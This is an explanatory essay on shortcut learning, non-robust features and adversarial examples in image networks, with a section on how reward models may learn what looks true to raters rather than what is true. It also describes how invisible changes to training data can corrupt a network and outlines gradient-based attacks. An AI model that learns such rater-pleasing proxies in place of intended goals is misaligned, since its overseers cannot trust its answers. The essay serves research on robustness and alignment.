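# How the features deep networks learn differ from those people notice, and what this means for learning human intentions from data

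## What a feature is, and why training ignores what people notice

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples, so nobody has to write a rule for recognising a cow or a helpful answer. This works very well, but people pick the examples with one pattern in mind, and the network may match them using a different one.

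This is a nuisance when an AI system is learning to recognize cows. It is more serious when the system is learning what people want, because nobody can write that down as a rule, so developers teach it largely through examples.

### Features, representations and classifiers

A feature is a function of the input that a network computes and can use for its output. For example, a computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The average of the green values in the lower half of the photograph is a feature. Whether the photograph shows a horned head is also a feature, although nobody could write out the arithmetic for it by hand. A network computes many features at once, and each layer builds its own from those of the layer before. The network encodes each input as a pattern of internal numbers, called activations, and this pattern is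 its representation of the input.

The last step is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the features *horns* and *green* each run from 0 to 1, and the classifier outputs "cow" whenever 4 × *horns* + 0 × *green* is greater than 2. Swapping the 4 and the 0 would make it a detector of green ground without changing the representation.

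Text works the same way. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) use an existing language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers. They leave DistilBERT unchanged and train a single linear layer to classify the text from those numbers, for instance as a favourable film review. Both words of praise and actors' names affect the numbers.

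Researchers who study the insides of networks often use "feature" more narrowly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things called features, including single neurons and the nodes of larger circuits. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, with a direction in the space of activations and a number for how strongly the pattern is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) tie the word to concepts and require that a feature affect the model's behaviour. They add that a concept may be a unit of information that the network reuses but people have no words for. The broad sense, any function the network computes and can use, covers all of these, including functions that no person would notice.

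### Training as the lowering of average loss

Each training example is a pair, an input x and a label y. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the network's output f(x) misses the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so that a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training searches for weights that make the average over all n examples small:

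average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. In practice, the procedure takes a batch of examples, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes and repeats with the next batch.

The formula contains inputs, labels and outputs, but no term for reasons. The person who labelled a photograph "cow" was looking at the animal, but the training set records only the photograph and the label. Two networks that give the same outputs on all n examples have the same average loss, even if they compute those outputs in different ways.

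### Every cow on grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment that has become standard. In a simplified version, a network learns to label photographs "cow" or "not cow" from fifty pictures of cows, all on green pasture, and fifty of camels, all on sand. It could get every label right by detecting cows, grass, or green in the lower half of the picture. If three networks, one using each method, all give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every photograph, each has an average loss of 0.01, so the loss gives no reason to prefer any of them.

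A million more photographs from the same source would not help, because the cows in them would stand on grass as well. The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold back some of the data at random and test the network on it, and that fails here for the same reason. Only pictures of a different kind separate the three rules:

| Photograph | Cow? | Grass? | Green in the lower half? |
|---|---|---|---|
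| Cow on green pasture (training) | yes | yes | yes |
| Camel on sand (training) | no | no | no |
| Cow on a beach (new) | yes | no | no |
| Camel on dry, yellow grass (new) | no | yes | no |

The example of the cow on the beach comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). *Recognition in Terra Incognita* reports how a commercial image-recognition service labelled three photographs of cows. It labelled one in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for one on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Three photographs are too few to measure the effect, so the researchers also used pictures from wildlife cameras at 20 fixed sites in the American Southwest. A classifier mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from sites it had trained on and 41% from new sites in the same region. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error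 rates fell to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new sites with most of the scenery removed, so scenery cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also differ between sites.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a cleaner demonstration using artificial images. They trained a small three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape or position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between position and category, so it had learned position. People classify such pictures by shape, but nothing in the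 training images indicated that shape was the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have relied on position. The preference for position therefore came from the network's design rather than the data.

Rival features do not always tie. When they differ in accuracy, average loss favours the better predictor, whether or not it is the one people had in mind. Arjovsky and colleagues work through a case with three quantities. The first, X₁, helps to cause Y, and the second, X₂, is a consequence of Y:

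Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

We can think of X₁ as rainfall upstream, Y as the height of a river, and X₂ as the reading on a gauge. The least-squares prediction of Y from both gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, that is 0.09 for the rain and 0.91 for the gauge, and with σ² = 20 the gauge gets 0.95. These weights minimize the expected squared error while the gauge works. If the gauge fails and X₂ jumps to a million, the prediction is worthless, while a rule that uses rainfall alone predicts as well as before.

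### Intended features and shortcuts

The intended feature is the one that the people who set the task wanted the network to use, such as the animal in the photograph. A shortcut is an unintended feature that predicts the label in the training data but can stop predicting it under distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it receives in use, such as the move from pastures to beaches. A human-salient feature is one that people notice and would name as a reason for their judgement.

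A salient feature is often the intended one, but not always. A hospital may want a network to find signs of disease that radiologists overlook, in which case nobody has noticed the intended feature. Shortcuts also vary in how noticeable they are. Anyone can see grass once they think to look for it, but some predictive patterns in images, called non-robust features, are invisible to people. Tiny changes to the picture can reverse these patterns.

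Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on what someone wants the network to detect. For a geographer who maps pasture from tourists' photographs, grass is the intended feature and the cow is the shortcut. So no analysis of the data alone can separate intended features from shortcuts.

A text experiment shows that a classifier can depend on a shortcut to a degree, without relying on it entirely. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews so that Morgan Freeman always or nearly always appeared in favourable reviews and Adam Sandler in unfavourable ones. The classifier trained in the ordinary way was right on 76% of unaltered test reviews. Its accuracy rose to 87% when the inserted name agreed with the review's verdict and fell to 57% when it didn't. Since 57% is still better than chance, the classifier had evidently also learned something about praise and blame,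 and used both.

Networks can learn shortcuts because the training data do not determine a single solution, a problem known as underspecification. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) stresses that networks with equally low loss can solve a problem in qualitatively different ways, and that these differences lead to different behaviour outside the training data.

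### Present, encoded, relied on

People who argue about what a network "has learned" often confuse three claims. A feature is present in the data if it can be computed from the inputs, regardless of what any network does with it. A network encodes a feature if the feature's value can be recovered from the network's activations. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature's value from the activations. A network relies on a feature to the extent that its output depends on that feature.

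A network may encode a feature poorly even when that feature is present and predicts the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which shape and colour predicted the label equally well. Probes could then read colour from the networks almost perfectly, but they read shape much less well, and in some layers less well than in an untrained network. On this evidence, "all" is too strong in Arjovsky and colleagues' claim that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

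A network can easily encode a value that its output doesn't depend on. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three internal values, i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input 2, 3, 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe would recover i + j without error from the first internal value, but the output would still be 9 if that value were replaced with 1,000.

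The same thing happens in networks that were not built to show it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision network trained to count objects. They copied activations from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that held objects, but copying those patches' activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, copying them changed the answer, even though the probe could recover the count only poorly. A probe's accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how much the network's answer depends on the information being probed.

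In language models the separation seems more a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and split those activations into 16,384 features. Of the 100 features best aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's own True-or-False answer was most sensitive, where chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. On statements not used for the ranking, with somewhat larger sets of features, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The probe was a poor guide to which features the model used, but clearly better than picking features at random.

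Showing that a model relies on a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and checks whether behaviour changes, and it reports that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the information. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) adds that the test task should be solvable only with the property, so that removing an encoding the model relies on must hurt performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) includes part of this requirement in its account of representation, on which a representation has the function of carrying information about the world and thereby driving appropriate behaviour. The i + j in the toy network would not qualify as a representation on this account.

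### Learning what people want from data

People convey their intentions to a network through three main kinds of data. They label examples, as when a moderator marks a comment as abusive. They give demonstrations, such as a well-written answer for the network to imitate. They also compare two outputs and choose the better one. Developers commonly use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores another network's outputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that the main techniques for aligning AI systems with human wishes, including instruction tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human preferences, work by shaping the model's training data, and so affect its internal workings only indirectly.

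So the cow problem carries over. The loss rewards matching the label, the words of the demonstration, or the rater's choice, but nothing records the reason behind any of these. For example, raters may compare answers to factual questions and mean to reward the true one. If they make no mistakes, "is true" and "looks true to the rater" fit their choices equally well. If they make mistakes, "looks true to the rater" fits better, and its relation to truth is roughly that of the gauge to the rain.

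A stand-in for human intentions can also be harder to expose than a grass detector. A researcher who suspects that a cow classifier is detecting grass can test it on a photo of a cow on a beach. To expose a stand-in for intentions, someone has to find a case where the stand-in and the intention disagree and then judge it correctly, which people may find hard. Much therefore depends on whether networks learn the intention or the stand-in by default when the data fit both.

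## Predictive patterns in images that people cannot see

Researchers found non-robust features, the predictive patterns that people cannot see, by studying adversarial examples. These are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the standard illustration of an adversarial example, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. People find no meaningful structure in the change even when researchers magnify it enough to see.

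To find such a change, an attacker uses a procedure like training but adjusts the picture instead of the network's weights. The attacker chooses a wrong label, works out which small change to each pixel would make that label more probable, makes those changes and repeats. Whenever the total change exceeds a fixed limit, the attacker shrinks it back. Researchers call this projected gradient descent. Some limit the largest change to any single number in the picture, while others limit the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

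Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and ship. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, each scaled to between 0 and 1. A change with a length of 0.5, spread evenly across these numbers, moves each by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A change of this length can reduce a standard network's accuracy from 95% to zero.

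Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning a change computed to fool one network often fools another with a different design and different training data. This would be odd if the errors were accidents of a particular network.

### Useful features and robustly useful features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of the errors networks make on adversarial examples arise because photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can change them to cause errors. Different networks learn similar patterns from similar data, so the same attack works on many of them.

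Their definitions cover the case of two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has done the worst possible within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

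Here, δ is any change the budget allows. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ = 0.

A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose every cat picture contains a faint speckle that moves each of the 3,072 numbers up or down by 0.01, and every dog picture contains the same speckle in reverse. Independent random variation of about 0.1 in each number hides the speckle from people. A network can flip the sign of each number that the speckle lowers in cat pictures, then average all 3,072. The average is +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a random error of only about 0.002, so the network is almost never wrong. But an attacker who moves every number in a cat picture by 0.02 against the speckle changes the average from +0.01 to −0.01, so the network classifies the picture as a dog even though it still looks like a cat to people.

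Ordinary training has no reason to avoid the speckle, since average loss depends only on how well a feature predicts. Adversarial training changes the objective so that fragility costs something:

minimise over the weights w: E[max over δ of loss(w, x + δ, y)]

For each batch of pictures, the procedure first runs an attack on the current network (seven steps in this study) to find changes that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. A network that relies on the speckle does badly on these pictures because the attack reverses the speckle every time.

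### Removing the fragile patterns from the data

If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. People cannot remove these patterns by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

They took each training picture, say of a ship, and recorded the activations in the robust network's last layer before the output. They then took a different, randomly chosen picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. The result kept the label "ship". The features that the robust network used still predicted the label about as well as before. Other features came mostly from the random starting picture, so they were unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the process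 with a standard network in place of the robust one.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy on unaltered test pictures | Under attack, length 0.25 | Under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
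| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

So changing only the data gave the network some robustness, although much less than adversarial training did. The control shows that rebuilding pictures does not by itself make a network robust.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

In the more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target label, and altered the picture slightly until a standard network gave it that label. They then relabeled the picture with the target label. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

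The experiment used two sets of target labels. In the random-label set, each picture got a random target. In the permuted-label set, each picture got the label after its own class on a fixed list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". The network trained on the random labels scored 63.3%, and the network trained on the permuted labels scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal classes, the networks scored 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

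The permuted labels are the stronger test, although the score is lower. With random labels, the visible content of a picture does not predict the label, so a network loses no accuracy in training by ignoring it. With permuted labels, the visible content perfectly predicts the wrong label, because every training picture that looks like a bird is labelled "cat". A network that learned from what people see would call new birds cats and score close to zero. This network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time, so it had mostly learned the invisible pattern even though a visible one was available.

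A further control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, which has few fragile features to exploit, the new network followed the visible content instead. It gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%.

Non-robust features also seem to partly explain why attacks made for one network fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the permuted-label set. The better a design learned from that set, the more often the original attacks fooled an ordinary network of the same design.

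### A mismatch between two rulers

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a simple mathematical case with two classes of normally distributed points. The classes have centres μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes their spread. The best classifier assigns a point x to a class by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to tell class A from class B. The first averages +2 in class A and −2 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The classifier weights each measurement by its class A mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 250. A typical member of class A scores 2 × 2 + 250 × 0.1 = 29. If an attacker lowers the second measurement by 0.2, the score falls to 4 − 25 = −21, and the classifier outputs "B".

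Whether 0.2 is a small move depends on the ruler. By ordinary distance it is small, since the centres of the clouds lie about 4 apart. In standard deviations of the second measurement it is a move of ten, which the data would practically never produce by chance. The classifier effectively measures in standard deviations, while the attacker's budget is in ordinary distance. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the extra loss from an attack comes from this mismatch. For an attacker who pays a penalty C for large changes, it equals

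Σᵢ (1 + 1/(C·vᵢ − 1))² − d

where vᵢ is the variance of the data in direction i and d is the number of directions. Directions with little variance contribute the most. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, so that the two rulers agree.

Adversarial training blends the rulers. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem, it learns the true centres but replaces each variance v with

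v/2 + k + √(kv + v²/4)

where k grows with the attacker's budget. With k = 0.1, the variances in the example rise from 1 and 0.0004 to about 1.19 and 0.107, and the weights change from 2 and 250 to about 1.7 and 0.9. A move of 0.2 can no longer flip a typical case. But the classifier now makes little use of its more accurate measurement, so robustness has a cost in accuracy.

Researchers measure changes to images by ordinary distance because changes that are small by this measure tend to look small to people, not because anything in the data makes it the right measure. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon" and conclude that robust and interpretable networks need human assumptions built into their training.

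### Leaks, bugs and wrong labels

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published other researchers' comments on this work, along with replies. One worry was that the altered pictures might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten simple features that small changes provably cannot reverse. A linear classifier trained on the random-label set using only these features scored 23.5% on normal test pictures. That is a minimum, since more complex robust features might leak more. On the permuted-label set the same method scored 6.8%, which is below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this worry was one of their reasons for building the permuted-label set. The 63.3% from the random-label set should therefore carry less weight than the 43.7% from the permuted-label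 set.

The formal definition also has a weakness. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition allows this, but point out that the permuted-label experiment rules it out. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still be paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on the attacked images would fail on normal pictures.

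Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran searched for changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the permuted-label experiment with the new attacks. The resulting network gave the correct label on 2.5% of normal pictures and the shifted label on 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible content.

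In a second example from Nakkiran, a network is easily fooled even though the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to distinguish nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early avoided the problem.

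Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the bugs will not remove the ones that do. This seems right, and the failure of Nakkiran's attacks to transfer even supports the link between transfer and shared features. But Nakkiran's figures also show that whether the invisible pattern outweighs the visible content depends on the details of the attack. When Nakkiran ran the permuted-label experiment with the standard attack and the 8/255 cap, the new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted one 40.4% of the time. With a cap on length, at five times the budget Ilyas and colleagues used, it gave the correct label 33.2% of the time and the shifted one 27.3%. The network still learned something from the invisible pattern in both cases.

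Nakkiran also concluded that someone who can make invisible changes to a training set can corrupt the network even if every label is correct. By the same arithmetic as in the permuted-label experiment, a network trained on such pictures would call cats birds, and make the corresponding error for every other class, about 44% of the time.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the altered pixels were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it relabel the unaltered training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the normal test. In another experiment, a network trained to read handwritten digits assigned digits to photographs of clothing. A second network, trained only on those photographs and the assigned digits, read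 91% of handwritten digits correctly. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, a process known as distillation.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that this explanation is equivalent to their own hypothesis. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network will learn that green suggests frog. The second network has then learned a feature from the first, and that feature helps on new pictures only if it predicts the correct label. They add that Nakkiran's altered pictures are just as consistent with the first network's outputs, yet a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Still, Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence that the features are invisible, since people can easily see green. The conclusion that people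 cannot see the features rests on the size of the changes and on the results with permuted labels.

### Do these features help with anything else?

The experiments so far all trained networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help under other kinds of training. They used three methods that need no labels, in which a network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. With each method, they trained networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust or only non-robust features, taking the non-robust features from a network trained on labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal pictures.

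On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across all training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of pictures, the lowest scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although non-robust features still reached 0.645 with label training. Attacks computed for a network trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular kind of training, not "real" features of the images.

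They also questioned whether training on the rebuilt pictures makes classifiers robust. Under a stronger set of attacks that changed each picture by a length of up to 0.5, an ordinary classifier trained on such pictures kept about 19% accuracy, close to the original 21.9%. But when attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, the worst of the training methods kept only 0.23%, so the rebuilt pictures do not make networks robust in general.

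How much this weakens the original claim depends on how the claim is used. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), which uses non-robust features to explain why adversarially trained networks overfit, notes that its explanation requires only that these features be useful for classification. The same is true for learning what people want, because a reward model's labels are human judgements and its training would still favour a pattern that helps only with predicting them. Li and colleagues do undermine the idea that these patterns are deep facts about cats and ships that people happen not to see.

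### Superposition

In another account, the cause is how networks store features as directions in the space of activations. A layer with 20 units has only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because switching on one feature also slightly switches on every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Networks can learn to ignore small amounts of interference, and the interference is usually small on ordinary inputs.

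Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this interference. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "cat" per feature, but 0.5 in total. The change looks like noise because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat". An attacker can do this at every layer.

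Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks trained to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. In networks this simple, researchers can measure superposition directly by counting the features stored per dimension. They can also control it, because networks store more features when each feature appears more rarely. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared from every input to a tenth of them. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, apart from one dip where the networks stored features in opposed pairs.

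They then tested the reverse effect by training the toy networks adversarially, which made them store fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the adversarially trained one. So in toy networks, superposition and robustness each affect the other.

The evidence from a realistic network is weaker. Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as a proxy. These are small networks that try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, with only a few active at once. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust versions of ResNet18. Attacked pictures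 also activated more features than normal ones. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, although a simpler one-step attack barely changed it.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on robustness, so their evidence from real networks covers only one direction of the argument. They say they cannot think of another reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct. But the account of Ilyas and colleagues appears to give one. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition would decrease as a side effect.

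### The images a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all possible images to which a network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. They call this set the perceptual manifold. To sample from it, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the probability passes 0.9. Most of the resulting images still look like noise to people.

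They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal directions of the samples:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes compare the 3,060 with the 20, but those figures come from different measures.

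The gap also appears in larger networks. In CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, the set of images that strongly matched "a photo of a bedroom" filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, as did the set for a string of random letters.

This would explain why attacks are so easy. If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, then every picture, including any picture of a dog, lies close to it. Salvatore and colleagues make the point exact for an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point is about

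(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, the first term is 510 when d is 10 and only 2 when d is 3,060.

The account predicts that more robust networks should accept smaller sets of images. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension of these sets fell as robustness rose, and random points lay further from the low-dimensional sets. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250, but the ratio was lower in a few of their classes, where some samples began to look right to people. One network that withstood 71% of attacks produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from sets with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

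The figures for the network and for people are not directly comparable, because the network's covers everything it accepts, while the one for people comes only from photographs. People would also accept a cat photograph with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions, as well as drawings and badly damaged prints. Nobody sampled the images people accept the way Salvatore and colleagues sampled those the network accepts. The gap is surely large, since people do not see cats in static, but its exact size is uncertain.

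### Where the accounts conflict

Either non-robust features or superposition can cause vulnerability without the other. The speckle classifier described earlier uses a single feature, so interference cannot explain why it fails. In the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, the correct output is a copy of the input, so the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. The networks fail because 100 features have to share 20 units. Nakkiran's black and white pictures show that fitting wrong labels can also be enough to cause vulnerability.

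These causes may well combine in a real network. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-picture experiments by saying that an attack towards "cat" activates many fragments of features useful for recognising cats, and that a new network learns from the fragments. This explanation still requires the fragments to predict the label on normal pictures, which is most of what Ilyas and colleagues claim. If superposition is the main cause, ordinary training should produce a robust network when there is enough room to store every feature separately, whereas such a network should remain vulnerable if the main cause is predictive but fragile patterns. Nobody has tested this on a realistic network, because nobody yet knows how to control superposition in one.

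Salvatore and colleagues reject the non-robust-feature account more openly. They argue that if particular features were the whole problem, robust networks would merely ignore those features, but instead the entire set of accepted images shrinks. This objection is not very convincing, because reliance on one fragile feature can also produce the large set they measured. The speckle classifier, for example, calls any picture with the right speckle a cat, whatever else the picture shows, so the set of images it accepts has as many dimensions as the pictures. Dimension and robustness are correlated across their 18 networks, but none was trained specifically to reduce dimension, so it remains unclear which causes the other.

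### Medical images

The extra patterns that networks find could be more valuable in medical images than in photographs of cats and frogs, which people already recognise easily. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Networks trained only on the mislabelled images beat chance on all five. They scored 59% on the tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%, and 82% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. These figures may somewhat overstate how predictive the non-robust features are, because the experiment used random target labels, the version in which Goh found leakage.

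The study also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. The ordinary networks did better on clean test images, scoring 89% against 76% on tissue slides and 83% against 73% on retinal scans. The order reversed when the images had blur, noise, altered contrast or similar damage. The ordinary network fell to 25% on tissue slides and 28% on retinal scans, while the adversarially trained one fell to 46% and 61%. The pneumonia X-rays were the only images on which the adversarially trained network did not do better after such damage.

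So the patterns that an attacker can reverse also tend to fail under image damage that nobody designed to fool a network. This is stronger evidence that these patterns are a practical problem than any result from deliberate attacks. But the images were only 32 pixels wide and the damage was artificial, so the results may differ for full-size scans from another hospital.

### Whether people respond to the same patterns

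People may not be completely blind to these patterns. Elsayed and colleagues gave ten networks an extra layer that blurs the edges of a picture roughly as the eye does, then altered pictures to fool all ten at once. They showed these pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them which of two classes, such as cat or dog, they had seen. They left out pictures with large green lawns because nearly all of those showed dogs.

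Any added noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so a drop in accuracy alone would prove little. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures to which the same alteration was added upside down, which adds just as much noise but should not point to the wrong class. In another condition, neither of the answers offered was correct. For example, people might have to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog", so any pull towards "dog" would come from the alteration. Elsayed and colleagues report that the alterations did influence people's choices.

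People could see these alterations, unlike those in the earlier experiments. They changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, or up to 40 when neither answer was correct. With unlimited time, people still recognised the original object. The result suggests that attacks which fool many networks at once carry some information that people also pick up at a glance. It does not show that people can use the much fainter patterns that Ilyas and colleagues used to train their networks.

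## Tests of whether people and networks rely on the same cues

A cue is a property of a picture, such as outline, texture or colour, that an observer can use to judge it. A person who recognises elephants by their outline and a network that recognises them by their skin will agree on ordinary photographs, because these usually show both. To find out which cues each relies on, researchers have to separate the cues or examine cases where people and networks disagree.

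### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first showed people and four convolutional networks black silhouettes and line drawings of objects, which lack the objects' texture. People recognised far more of them than the networks did. But the networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and had never been shown a line drawing, so they might have done worse simply because the pictures were unfamiliar.

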